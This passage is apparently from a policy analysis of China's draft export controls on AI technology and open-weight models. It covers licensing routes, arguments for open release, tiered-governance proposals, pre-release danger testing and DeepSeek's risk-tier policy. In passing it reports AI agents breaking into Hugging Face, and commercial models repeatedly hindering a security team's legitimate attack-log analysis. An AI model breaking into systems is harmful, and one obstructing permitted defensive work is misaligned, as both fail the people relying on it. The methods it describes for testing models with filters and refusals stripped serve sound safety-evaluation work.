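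This ambiguity matters more for the future of open weights than the 2-trillion-parameter line. A developer can comply with a licensing rule by applying for a licence, but can comply with a prohibition only by making the model weaker or keeping the weights in China. A week after the draft came out, The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reported that Moonshot had already removed cyber-related data from K3.1 Pro's training.

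### Two routes for open source

MOFCOM treats technology that is already public differently from technology a company is about to publish. AI technology that has "entered the public domain" through open-source release, academic papers or similar means would fall outside the controls. Akin reads this exemption as covering every AI entry, including the prohibited ones. The exemption makes practical sense because nobody can recall published weights.

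A new release can't use this exclusion. National Law Review says that a first release of restricted technology isn't "already public", so the company would have to go through the automatic licence instead. Otherwise every company could avoid the rule by claiming that its own upload had put the model in the public domain. The same should apply to new versions. Kimi K3's weights are public, but K3.1 Pro's weights were different, and nobody outside Moonshot had them until the company published them.

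The distinction gives companies a reason to release models sooner. ChinaTalk points out that a developer with a model above the thresholds could release it before the new catalogue takes effect and never need a licence for it. The draft may therefore increase the number of open releases for a few months.

For new releases, MOFCOM says that automatic licences and other measures will "basically" allow companies to export as soon as they report. Global Times, a state newspaper, put it in English as exports proceeding "upon registration". The ministry offers the same treatment to companies that build and run their own computing centres abroad, have chips manufactured there, do joint research with foreign resources or take part in setting international standards. For one restricted model, the treatment would depend on how it reached foreign users:

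| How foreign users get the model | Treatment in MOFCOM's proposal |
|---|---|
| Through the developer's API, app or website | No technology export licence |
| As a "lightweight" version on their own devices | No technology export licence, but "lightweight" has no definition |
| By downloading newly published weights | Automatic licence |
| From the developer's own cloud servers abroad | Automatic licence possible if the risk is relatively controllable |
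| By receiving the weights privately under a contract | Ordinary licence |
| By downloading weights that were already public | Outside the controls |

The scheme slightly favours closed models. A company that keeps its weights in China and sells access through an API needs no licence, while one that publishes its weights needs an automatic one. This advantage becomes large if the licence isn't automatic in practice.

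MOFCOM hasn't settled most of the details that would decide that. It hasn't said which office would grant the licence, what an applicant would have to submit, how long a decision would take or on what grounds officials could refuse. Colville found no established procedure for automatic licences for technology exports. China has had automatic licences for imports of goods since 2004, usually with a wait of ten working days, and the Foreign Trade Law provides for them where the government wants to monitor trade in goods.

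Developers would want to avoid the ordinary licence. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, an exporter must apply before it begins serious negotiations with a foreign buyer, and the local commerce and science authorities have 30 working days to decide. If they agree, the exporter signs a contract and applies again, and MOFCOM has another 15 working days. The two reviews can take nine weeks in total, not counting the negotiation. The process would also make little sense for an open release, which has no buyer and no contract.

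A wait of ten working days would change little, because the largest developers already leave ten to sixteen days between launching a model and publishing its weights. If they applied on launch day, the quicker releases would slip by a few days. Nine weeks would be a serious delay in a field where a new flagship appears every month, and even an ordinary licence can take longer in practice. Colville says the rare-earth controls of April 2025 severely disrupted supplies abroad because MOFCOM was slow to process standard licences, though this hasn't happened with automatic ones. He expects open-sourcing to continue, with officials more interested in monitoring releases than in obstructing them. But he also thinks the ministries have given themselves the means to delay or block a release later.

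The term "open source" also needs a definition. If MOFCOM uses it as People's Daily does, a developer could qualify without publishing its training data. Custom licences are harder to classify. The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence* contrasts Kimi K3's licence with traditional open-source ones, and many software developers wouldn't call it open source because of its conditions for large companies. If MOFCOM excluded such licences, the largest Chinese releases of 2026 would have needed an ordinary export licence under these rules.

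In its answers, MOFCOM also promises "more facilitation and support" for technology exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, an international body that China proposed in 2025. This covers exports that members need to build up their AI capacity, share technology or write rules together. The promise has little bearing on open weights so far, since anyone in any country can download a published file. It would matter if China stopped open releases but still wanted to supply friendly governments. A member state might then privately receive weights that nobody else could get, though MOFCOM hasn't said it intends this.

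The automatic licence applies to restricted technology. For prohibited technology, National Law Review lists no facilitation. The only exclusion is for technology that is already public, which does not help a company that wants to publish something for the first time.

### Three models under the draft

Kimi K3 meets two of the three tests for core technology because its 2.8 trillion parameters put it well over the limit and it ranked third overall on Artificial Analysis's index at its release. But Moonshot published the weights on 27 July 2026, almost three months before the draft, so they now fall under the exclusion for public technology. If Moonshot had waited until the new catalogue was in force, it would have needed an automatic licence, assuming that K3's custom licence counts as open source and that its hacking capabilities stay below the prohibited thresholds.

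A new model of about 1 trillion parameters is harder to classify. The original Kimi K2, from July 2025, has 1 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active, and Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to The Decoder's *Kimi-K2 is the next open-weight AI milestone from China after Deepseek*. By the formula, that took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, or 3% of the compute threshold. A new model like it would therefore need a licence only if it ranked in the global top 10 on some measure. If it ranked fifteenth for general ability and wasn't widely used, its developer could publish it freely, provided that no other entry applied. If it came seventh for usage on OpenRouter, officials could ask for a licence. Since the test applies at the time of export, whether the model needs a licence could change between the day the company announces the weights and the day it uploads them.

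Suppose a company builds a model with 30 billion parameters, all active, to write attack code. Training it on 10 trillion tokens would take 1.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, less than the K2-sized model. It has 1.5% of the parameters that would trigger the size test, and nobody may have ranked it. Even so, if it meets the malicious-code thresholds, the company couldn't export it, publish it or apply for an automatic licence. If it only finds vulnerabilities and doesn't write the attacks, it would be restricted technology and the company could publish it under the automatic licence, so the legal outcome could depend on a few points on a test of hacking skill.

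### The first registrations

Two companies completed interim registration within a week. Yuyuantantian wrote on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and had completed both open-source release and licensing for use overseas. The Business Times called this "approval" in its headline, but the interim system only requires a filing. The cases show that MOFCOM's registration system was working and that officials could process an open release quickly. Nobody can apply for an automatic licence yet, so the cases don't show how one would work.

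The post named no model versions, destination countries or authorisation documents, according to Exame's *DeepSeek e MiniMax concluem registro para exportar IA* (2026). MiniMax told Reuters that it had registered "some recently released and upcoming models" for open-source release and overseas licensing, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记*. So a company can apparently register a model before releasing it.

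DeepSeek's registration may have covered DeepInfer, a system for running models more efficiently that the company open-sourced on 20 October, but nobody has confirmed this. Colville uses DeepInfer to show how the draft could reach beyond models themselves. The core-technology entry covers methods for running a listed model faster, and DeepInfer supports DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which topped OpenRouter's usage ranking. If officials accept that ranking, DeepSeek would need a licence to publish such a tool under the final rules.

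Kimi K3.1 Pro would be the most informative case, because it was the largest new open-weight release after the registration duty began. Moonshot launched it on 23 October and published the weights on 4 November, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, like K3, so it meets the size test, and its weights weren't public on 16 October. On a plain reading, Moonshot had to register before uploading the weights.

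It is unconfirmed whether Moonshot registered. On 24 October the Russian edition of the business magazine Inc. reported that it was unknown whether the regime would apply to K3.1 Pro's weights. Neither Metro Libre's account of the November release nor the People's Daily article celebrating it on 21 November mentions registration. The Party's newspaper would be unlikely to praise a release that had just broken a Ministry of Commerce order, so probably either Moonshot registered or officials told it that it didn't need to.

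## The case that open weights already serve Beijing's interests

MOFCOM's draft would let a developer publish a frontier model after doing little more than reporting it. The case for requiring no more than that is that open releases already give Beijing several things it wants, at a risk it can accept. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) collects much of this case from Chinese legal scholars, company founders and engineers.

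Officials' past behaviour supports the view that open weights already serve Beijing's interests. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the government can stop Chinese companies from releasing weights, by law or by other means. Since it allowed the releases of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, he concludes that officials didn't see them as an unacceptable risk.

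### Independence from suppliers

At a May 2026 roundtable convened by the intellectual property court of China's Supreme People's Court, Gu Lingyun of Peking University described open weights as "digital infrastructure carrying implications for sovereignty". The next month, Zhang Huibin, a professor at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, and Xu Lei gave the reasoning in a journal article, which Cheung and Wang summarise.

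If a Chinese bank relies on a foreign closed model, its data leaves the country, nobody in China can inspect the model, and the supplier can cut the bank off at any time. A closed model from a Chinese company solves the first two problems, but that company could still end the service. If the bank holds the weights, it can keep using the model whatever happens to the supplier, run it on machines with no internet connection, and test and retrain it on confidential records. The same goes for ministries and the armed forces.

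Recent events have made the fear of a cut-off more concrete. On 12 June 2026 the US government applied export controls to two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which forced Anthropic to restrict foreigners' access, according to Financial Express' *What is WAICO?*. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* reports that Z.ai released a large open model a day after Anthropic cut off Fable 5 abroad. Chinese officials had started using local copies of DeepSeek's models long before that. Meinhardt and colleagues cite a March 2025 report that at least 72 local government agencies had built versions of them into their systems.

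This is a good argument for institutions having their own copies of the weights, but publication is only one way to provide them. It is the simpler way, since a county office can download a model without negotiating a contract, and private copies would be hard to keep secret once thousands of institutions had them. Still, a government that cared only about its own institutions could have developers deliver the weights privately to ministries, banks and the army, which would be just as independent as if the weights were public.

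### Scarce computing power

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors in May 2026 that China has only five percent of the computing power of the United States, which puts it two years behind. The figure comes from a leaked record of the meeting, and Liang hasn't confirmed the recording, according to The Low Down, a business newsletter that translated parts of it. Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* also relies on minutes of the meeting.

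The gap also appears large, though less extreme, when measured by spending. According to Cheung and Wang, the four largest American technology companies spent at least 350 billion dollars on AI in 2025, while their Chinese counterparts spent under 40 billion, or at most about 11% as much. One year's spending doesn't measure all the chips a country has, so the spending gap needn't match the chip gap.

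Open weights let Chinese developers spread their models without supplying all the chips needed to serve users, because outside companies and programmers run the models on their own machines. *Two Loops* (2026), a report by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, describes China as short of advanced chips and organised around open development and rapid deployment.

When outside companies host Chinese open-weight models, Chinese developers have more chips left for training. Hosting can take a lot of computing. At two operations per active parameter, Kimi K3 needs about 2.1 × 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP to process each token. People's Daily reports that OpenRouter's customers used 119.1 trillion tokens from Chinese models in the week of 9 to 15 November. If K3 had processed all of them, it would have used about 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, slightly more than the largest Chinese training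 runs. The real total was probably much lower, because many customers use smaller models and hosts can avoid some computation on repeated text. Some of the computing also ran on the developers' own servers, so it didn't free any of their chips.

The claim that outsiders improve the models in ways that help their developers is harder to support. Cheung and Wang cite a count of more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen on Hugging Face. Many people therefore build on Qwen, but the count doesn't show how much of their work Alibaba can use in its next model. They also don't supply the chips Alibaba needs to train it.

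### A market for Chinese chips

Liang also told the investors that Chinese products were "rapidly dismantling" the advantage that Nvidia gets from CUDA, the software that developers use to program its chips. Chinese hardware is further behind. He said it takes four Huawei chips to match one of Nvidia's, and that Chinese factories can't make enough of them.

Open weights help chipmakers improve the software that runs models on their chips. To run a large model well, engineers must divide it among many chips, move data between them quickly and write efficient code for each operation. With the published weights, they can tune all this on the model itself without waiting for the developer's permission. Chinese chipmakers also need popular models that run well on their products. At the July 2026 conference in Shanghai, Huawei showed a cluster of 8,192 chips designed to work without American semiconductors,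 according to AI Central's *China Plants The Flag*.

Nvidia's engineers can download the same weights, however, and Huawei is big enough to get a model early under a private agreement. Publishing the weights probably matters most to smaller Chinese chipmakers and to customers who want to test a Chinese chip before buying it.

Washington has found it easier to restrict chips than published models. In January 2025 it issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of advanced closed models but exempted published weights. It rescinded the rule two days before it was due to take effect. Zhang and Xu concluded that American regulators would find it hard to stop Chinese models from spreading. They wrote this before July, when, according to Cheung and Wang, discussion in Washington shifted towards banning open models by country of origin.

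### Developing countries and the World AI Cooperation Organization

Zhang also argues that open models can spread Chinese rules, because countries that adopt them as a "digital public good" will "naturally accept the technical standards and governance norms that come with it". Zhang calls this "using technology to carry rules" and considers it more persuasive than exporting the rules alone.

China pursues this mainly through the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), headquartered in Shanghai. Representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). CCTV reported eight more signatories at the end of July, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania. By November there were 38 signatories, and China's foreign ministry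 said China had been the first to ratify the agreement.

The organisation is open to any state and has a council that takes decisions and a secretariat that carries them out (SESEC, *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*). RCC, a communications body for the former Soviet region, says its functions include harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting an open-source ecosystem.

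Cheung and Wang compare WAICO with the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China founded to offer development finance. WAICO mainly offers its members access to models, and they already have much of that access. This makes the offer believable, but it leaves Beijing little to withhold from a government that takes the models and ignores the rules.

The offer meets a real demand. Xiao, vice-dean of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, argues in *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness* that American companies are becoming gatekeepers of frontier AI and that this narrows developing countries' choices. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called open source an important path to wide access, according to Caixin's *世界人工智能合作组织在上海成立 29个创始成员国签署协定* (2026). But free weights don't provide computing power, and an Iranian official at WAICO's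 first summit, in Beijing, asked for affordable access to both computing power and models, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*.

It is less clear that countries adopting China's open models will also adopt its rules. A government can retrain Qwen, as Singapore's programme did, and apply its own laws to the model. A permissive licence doesn't require the government to accept Chinese standards. Standards seem more likely to spread through whatever a country buys along with the model. Meinhardt and colleagues note that Huawei markets DeepSeek's models as part of its cloud services in South Africa and elsewhere in sub-Saharan Africa. They warn that countries using an open model through a foreign company's cloud may still depend on that company.

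WAICO's reach is limited so far. The Business Times' *Waico* reports that no G7 or EU country was among the first 29 signatories, but argues that the organisation can shape how countries adopt AI without formal authority. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China writes in DigiChina's *Forum* that China's earlier attempts to set up technology governance bodies weren't particularly successful. She finds this offer more attractive than most, but wants a broader range of countries to join before she believes it is gaining traction.

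### Why developers want to publish

Chinese developers have their own reasons to publish weights, so the state doesn't have to order or pay for each release. Li Zixuan, a product and strategy director at Z.ai, said in an interview cited by Cheung and Wang that the company's flagship was closed in 2024. Z.ai's leaders changed their minds because DeepSeek's R1 showed that an open model could make a company famous and still bring in business. Li also said that a Chinese company has to be open to enter the American market, because "people just don't accept your API". American customers who won't send data to a Chinese company may still run its model on their own servers.

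Liang has put more weight on recruitment and reputation. Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying that open source is "cultural, not just commercial", and that giving back attracts talent. Yang Zhilin, Moonshot's chief executive, told People's Daily that developers worldwide were starting to use Chinese open models as benchmarks and that overseas institutions were studying them. Rivals also push each other towards openness. Baidu's chief executive had been one of China's strongest advocates of closed models, but Baidu published the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025, as Meinhardt and colleagues recount.

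Developers' support for open weights has limits. According to The Strategist, Z.ai co-founder Tang Jie wrote in People's Daily in May 2025 that the industry should treat open and closed source as "two legs". He argued that using both would help the ecosystem grow and protect national security. The same article reports that Moonshot's researchers favoured open releases, while its marketing team wanted the higher revenue of a closed model.

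### Who could run the largest models

A senior machine learning engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang in July 2026 that publishing the weights of China's most advanced models changes little. Most people don't have the computing power to run them at a scale that would threaten China's security, the engineer said. The United States, the one actor that does, already has stronger models.

The cost of hardware partly supports this. Webster says the most capable models can need millions of dollars' worth of equipment to run at full capacity. But a single attacker doesn't need to serve thousands of users at once, or to own the equipment. The attacker could pay a company that already hosts the model. That company could refuse, but the attacker could also rent servers and run a copy more privately. For a short project, the rental cost matters more than the price of the machines.

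Smaller models derived from an open release need even less hardware. DeepSeek trained a set of models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters to imitate the reasoning of R1, which has 671 billion. At four bits per parameter, R1's weights take up about 336 gigabytes. The largest of the smaller models takes up about 35 gigabytes, which fits on a good workstation, and the smallest takes up less than one. The size of the original model therefore isn't a reliable limit on who can use what it has learned. The smaller models are generally less capable than R1, though, so this example doesn't show that a small copy would keep a frontier model's most dangerous skills.

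Webster makes a stronger version of the engineer's argument. He says an attacker needs expertise and resources as well as a good model, and he isn't sure many groups lack only the model. He also doubts open models threaten Communist Party rule. Chinese users have to verify their identities to get online and to use the large platforms, so officials could probably trace anyone who used a private model to organise opposition.

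These arguments fit the models of 2026 better than future ones, because hardware gets cheaper and the engineer's point about the United States holds only while American models are stronger.

### Xi Jinping's July speech

President Xi Jinping's speech at the World AI Conference on 17 July 2026 is the highest-level statement in favour of openness. In the first of his four "observations" about AI, he urged countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing" (Xi 2026, *Full text*, official English text). In the second, he called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. Near the end, he said governments should "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

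Many people took the speech as an endorsement of open models. Quartz (2026) wrote that Xi had presented China as the leading advocate of open-source AI. In DigiChina's forum, Schaefer read it as a sign that China wasn't ready to give up open source despite its safety concerns. She thinks the popularity of Chinese models gives Beijing a rare chance to make other countries depend on its technology. Even so, she expects more testing of models before release and stricter rules on what companies can publish, which would go well beyond registration.

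Webster and The Strategist, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's publication, both argue that the stronger interpretations go too far. They trace the Chinese phrase for "open source and openness", 开源开放, to the government's 2017 AI development plan, which predates today's large language models. State media have since used it for cloud computing and datasets, according to The Strategist, and Xinhua used it in March 2026 for the design of AI chips. The Strategist concludes that the phrase is vague enough for China to withdraw open models without contradicting Xi.

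Webster emphasizes the second observation more. He connects the pairing to Xi's 2014 statement that "development is the foundation of security, and security is a precondition of development". He thinks officials have embraced open models but haven't yet decided how to balance them against control.

The meaning of "control" is also uncertain. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, another contributor to the forum, notes that in Chinese policy the term can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. She says this was Xi's first known mention of loss of control in connection with AI.

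The narrower reading fits the text better. Xi didn't mention weights or frontier models. His concrete promises to developing countries were 5,000 places on training programmes and seminars, cooperation centres, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. None of them commits China to publishing a model. In a statement, the conference's chair called an open-source ecosystem "an important path" to inclusive AI, but also asked governments to respect companies' "independent choices" on matters such as intellectual property.

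The speech still helps companies that want to publish. Two days later Alibaba said that Qwen3.8 would be open, after keeping its previous model closed, and Xi's call for openness was the likely reason, according to The Strategist. An official who wanted to block a release would now have to reconcile that with Xi's speech. The official could do so by citing the second observation, though, and MOFCOM referred to both openness and control when it justified its draft in October.

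### Which benefits need the best model to be open

Most of these arguments are about open models in general. They support frontier releases only where an older or smaller model wouldn't do as well.

| Benefit | If companies published only older or smaller models |
|---|---|
| Independence for Chinese institutions | Mostly kept, if developers supplied the newest weights privately |
| Hosting by companies abroad | Lost for the newest model, kept for the rest |
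| Tuning of Chinese chips | Mostly kept, though smaller chipmakers might have to wait |
| Access for developing countries | Mostly kept |
| Fame, trust and recruitment | Weakened, especially for startups |

Alibaba's record is good evidence that a company can win wide adoption without publishing its best model. Qwen overtook Meta's Llama in September 2025 to become the most downloaded family of language models on Hugging Face, according to Meinhardt and colleagues. At the time, Alibaba still kept its larger Max models closed. Meinhardt and colleagues also found that people liked DeepSeek's early models because they were cheap to run, adaptable and good enough for many uses. A ministry with a small budget is likely to choose a model for similar reasons, and may not have the hardware for one of Kimi K3's size.

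Fame depends more on being near the frontier. Webster says that DeepSeek showed the world, and probably many Chinese officials, that China wasn't as far behind as they had thought. A year-old model could hardly have done that, or persuaded Z.ai to change its strategy. Hosting also matters most when a flagship model is new, because demand can then exceed what a startup can serve, as it did with Moonshot's K3. Publishing the weights six months later would have done little for the customers Moonshot couldn't take on.

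How many models China could withhold without losing users also depends on what else people can download. Meinhardt and colleagues counted 22 releases from five Chinese developers that ranked above the best American open model in December 2025 on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models' answers. With that lead, Chinese companies could have kept their newest models closed for a while and still offered most of the best open ones.

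## The case for release by tier, with review of the most capable models

China could hold back a few of its strongest models and still keep most of what it gains from open weights. Many Chinese legal scholars want a rule based on this idea, which they call tiered governance (分级管理). Developers would publish basic models freely, submit frontier models for review and keep the most sensitive ones inside China. The proposals differ a good deal on how to sort models into tiers.

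### The court roundtable and the state media version

Chen Bing of Nankai University set out a three-tier scheme at the May 2026 roundtable of the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court. Gu Lingyun praised open weights there as sovereign infrastructure but also worried that developers and regulators would lose track of altered copies.

Under Chen's scheme, as Cheung and Wang report it, basic and general-purpose technology would need only a regulatory filing. Strategic and frontier technology would face "substantive export controls" and a security assessment. Core technology that bears on national security would in principle stay closed or get only a limited release within a strictly controlled scope. Such a release could mean giving the weights to vetted universities or ministries, which isn't an open release in the usual sense.

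The roundtable is better evidence that legal experts had come to take tiering seriously than that the government had chosen it. The proposal was a speaker's rather than the court's, and an intellectual property court doesn't decide what companies may export.

State media took the idea to a general audience on 27 July, when the CCTV account Yuyuantantian published a long post about open models. The post quoted an unnamed specialist in AI industry policy, who said that basic capabilities can be open and some frontier capabilities can be open to a limited degree, while high-risk ones need access controls and safety evaluation. The specialist also said that developers should assess dangerous capabilities before release, and that someone should be responsible afterwards for disclosing vulnerabilities, reporting major incidents and governing derivative models.

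Nobody can put access controls on a file that anyone may download, so requiring them for high-risk capabilities amounts to keeping the weights private. The post doesn't make this explicit. It was aimed mainly at Washington, which was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open models, and it presented tiered governance as the reasonable alternative to an "indiscriminate blockade". That makes it weaker evidence about China's own plans than it first appears. Still, the account told its readers that supporting openness doesn't mean letting every capability spread unconditionally, and officials could cite that statement if they ever want to stop a release.

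### How the proposals differ

Huang Li, whose research has support from a major National Social Science Fund project, sorts models by the harm they could do. Huang wants the government to draw up a "negative list" of what developers may not publish. The list would bar the release of a model's weights, whatever its size, if someone could use them to work out how to synthesize the components of chemical or biological weapons, or to find vulnerabilities in computer systems.

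Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences led the group that drafted the model AI law. The draft also has a negative list, but that list covers AI activities in general. A national AI authority would write it. Developers would need a permit for any activity on the list and would only have to make a filing for the rest.

Zhang Linghan, who directs the Institute of AI Law at China University of Political Science and Law, also supports tiered regulation. Zhang Huibin, who sees open weights as a way to spread Chinese rules abroad, does too, so support for tiers isn't limited to people who distrust open models.

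| Proposal | Who decides | Test | What a developer must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen Bing | Regulators and export-control officials; no agency named | How advanced the technology is, and whether it bears on national security | A filing for basic models; a passed security assessment for frontier ones |
| Huang Li | The government, by writing the list | Whether the weights could help make chemical or biological weapons or find vulnerabilities | That the model falls outside the list |
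| Zhou Hui's group | A national AI authority | Whether the activity is on the negative list | That it meets the permit conditions, if listed; otherwise a filing |
| Announcement 48 (draft) | MOFCOM, with the science ministry | Training data, capability and sensitive use | For open-source release of restricted technology, a report to MOFCOM |

Suppose a company trains a frontier model that is good at finding software flaws but doesn't write attacks. Huang would keep its weights private. Chen would send it to a security assessment, which it might pass. MOFCOM's draft would classify it as restricted technology, and the company could publish it with an automatic licence. The term "tiered governance" therefore covers rules that would treat the same model quite differently.

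Huang's list looks the strictest, although much depends on the word "could". Almost any strong coding model can find some vulnerabilities, and the list, as Cheung and Wang describe it, sets no minimum level of skill. On a literal reading, it would probably have barred several models that Chinese companies have already published, including GLM-5.3, which found vulnerabilities that Z.ai at first listed publicly. It would also deny defenders those models. Yuyuantantian gives GLM-5.2 as an example of a useful open model. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the security team ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines to analyse the attack logs, because the commercial models it had tried first kept hindering the work. A workable negative list would need to set a limit on how much help a model can give.

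### How far Announcement 48 adopts the idea

Cheung and Wang wrote in August that tiering hadn't yet reached legislation. Two months later, MOFCOM proposed a rule that included part of it, without needing a new AI law. Jincheng Tongda & Neal explain that China already classes technology exports as prohibited, restricted or free, and that companies exporting free technology only have to register the contract. Chen's tiers match these classes closely. MOFCOM says the great majority of AI technology would remain freely exportable, and Chen would similarly require only a filing for basic models.

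However, the draft leaves out the security assessment that gives Chen's middle tier its force. With an automatic licence, a frontier model released as open source would be treated roughly as Chen proposed for basic models. Akin notes that MOFCOM hasn't released all the details of its easing measures, so an assessment could still become a condition of the automatic licence. If it did, China would have something close to Chen's scheme without changing the classes.

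The top tier is also narrower than the scholars' versions in one respect, because none of the prohibited AI entries that Akin lists deals with chemical or biological weapons, which are half of Huang's list. The entries concern attack code, core data, agents in highly sensitive settings and systems that verify whether media are genuine. Another law might still cover a model that helped with such weapons, but officials would have no obvious entry in the draft to cite.

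Announcement 48 adopts the tiers but mostly omits the review. Officials would learn that a company was about to publish a frontier model, but for now they would have no stated safety question to ask about it.

### What a review would have to measure

A working review needs a threshold that the developer and the regulator both know in advance. Setting one means picking a harm, choosing a test that tracks it, and deciding which score makes a model too dangerous to release. The last step is the hardest, because a test score isn't a probability of harm. A model that answers expert biology questions correctly may still be of little help to someone in a laboratory. Reviewers have to infer the risk of harm from the score, and they can reasonably disagree.

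Since nobody can recall published weights, the test also has to take place before the upload and use the exact version the company plans to publish.

Reviewers must then work out how other people could make the model more dangerous. Anyone who downloads it can run it without the filters on the developer's hosted version, train away its refusals, and train it to be better at the dangerous task. A careful evaluator therefore does all of this before release and measures the result. OpenAI did so before it published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, training them to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

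In a hypothetical case, the regulator requires a publishable model to complete fewer than 40 of 100 simulated break-ins. The candidate completes 5 with its hosted filters on, 18 with them off, and 33 after the evaluators retrain it on examples of attacks. All three results are under the limit, but the margin shrinks from 35 to 7. Testing only with the filters on would have missed this. The reviewer has to decide whether a margin of 7 is enough to cover what outsiders may achieve later with more money, better tools and no deadline.

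The evaluator should be independent of the developer, which has a stake in the result. An outside evaluator needs access to the unreleased weights, enough chips to retrain them and, for some biological tests, specialists who can handle sensitive material. Sharing a flagship model's weights before release is a commercial risk, so the developer would want some assurance that they won't leak to a rival.

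### What China has

China has most of these pieces in some form, but they are mainly voluntary. The fullest public scheme is the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, published in July 2025 by the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. It uses "red lines" for intolerable outcomes and "yellow lines" as early warnings. Models below the yellow line are in a green zone and can be deployed routinely. Those in the yellow zone need stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. If a model crosses a red line, its development or deployment should be suspended.

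The team that wrote the framework also tested models and published the results that month. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for hacking or uncontrolled AI research. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation, and the team couldn't rule out that most also belonged there for biological and chemical risks. These results show that Chinese institutions can run a broad set of danger tests and will publish uncomfortable findings. They are weak evidence about Kimi K3 or other 2026 models, because the tested models are too old.

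The China AI Safety and Development Association, which launched in February 2025 alongside the AI summit in Paris, is the nearest Chinese counterpart to the British and American government AI safety institutes. It brings together existing bodies, including Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Laboratory, and represents China in discussions abroad. Its members have the expertise to test models before release, but the association isn't a regulator and can't hold up a release.

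Companies have started to build their own procedures. The most detailed is DeepSeek's, which the company published on 3 December 2026 in a 12-page summary. 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, describes how DeepSeek will sort each candidate in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. In each area the company compares the candidate with other models:

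- **L1:** below the strongest open-weight model. DeepSeek may publish the weights.
- **L2:** at or above the strongest open-weight model but below the frontier. DeepSeek must analyse how close the model comes to its red lines, apply mitigations (preferably ones that still work after release), consider releasing in stages, and get approval from its ethics committee.
- **L3:** at or above the frontier. DeepSeek won't publish the weights unless the analysis leaves a documented safety margin below the red line.

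This scheme sets tiers by capability in each area of risk, so it is closer to Huang's approach than to MOFCOM's parameter count. As Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) notes, a model can trail the leaders in general rankings and still be worryingly capable at one task. DeepSeek also decides separately about its hosted service and the weights, so approval for the service doesn't carry over to the weights.

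According to 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, DeepSeek will remove the filters that protect its hosted service when it tests each model it plans to publish, though 程 lists this only among the conditions for L2. This is a real improvement on testing a chatbot, but it shows only how the model behaves as released. Neither 刘 nor 程 mentions tests on retrained copies.

A further weakness of the comparison with other models is that the baseline rises as stronger models are released. Suppose the strongest open model scores 60 on a hacking test and DeepSeek has a candidate that scores 64. The candidate is L2 and gets the full analysis. Once DeepSeek publishes it, anybody's next model at 63 would count as L1 under the same policy. Each release can be only slightly more dangerous than the one before, but ten of them can add up to a much larger increase in danger than anyone approved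 in one step. DeepSeek seems aware of this, since its risk estimates must record a model's cumulative as well as marginal contribution. Fixed red lines would also help at L2 and L3, but Actualno quotes the company as saying that its red lines rest mainly on expert judgement and an emerging international discussion.

The committee that applies all this has at least seven members, including a chair and two deputies, drawn from DeepSeek's management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It can invite outside experts when it sees a need. 刘 doubts whether companies will keep self-imposed promises once safety and commercial interests conflict, and that conflict could easily arise in a committee of employees.

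Some outside review exists, but it is limited. DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI to assess DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 independently, and Concordia published its findings on 25 November. The suffix appears to be a date. If it is, the report came out more than three months after that version of the model, too late to stop its release, though it could still inform the next one. Tencent released Hy4's weights with a safety card covering hacking and biological risk. According to ITHome, Tencent's own security laboratories, Xuanwu and Keen, conducted the audit that found no obvious offensive capability.

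Review of models before release is therefore limited in China more by a lack of authority and routine procedure than by a lack of knowledge. No Chinese rule requires a company to let outsiders examine a model before it publishes the weights, or to act on a bad test result.

### Size, delay and ageing thresholds

Critics can fairly say that size is a poor proxy for danger, since a small model built for hacking may do more harm than a much larger general one. Defenders of tiering can reply that size should decide which models are tested, not which are permitted. A developer knows its model's parameter count and training compute before testing, so these figures make it easy to select models for testing, whereas testing every small model for biological risk would waste scarce specialists' time. This reply works for general models but misses small specialised ones, which a regulator would have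 to catch by asking what the developer trained the model to do. MOFCOM's draft does a little of this with its separate entries for hacking and sensitive uses.

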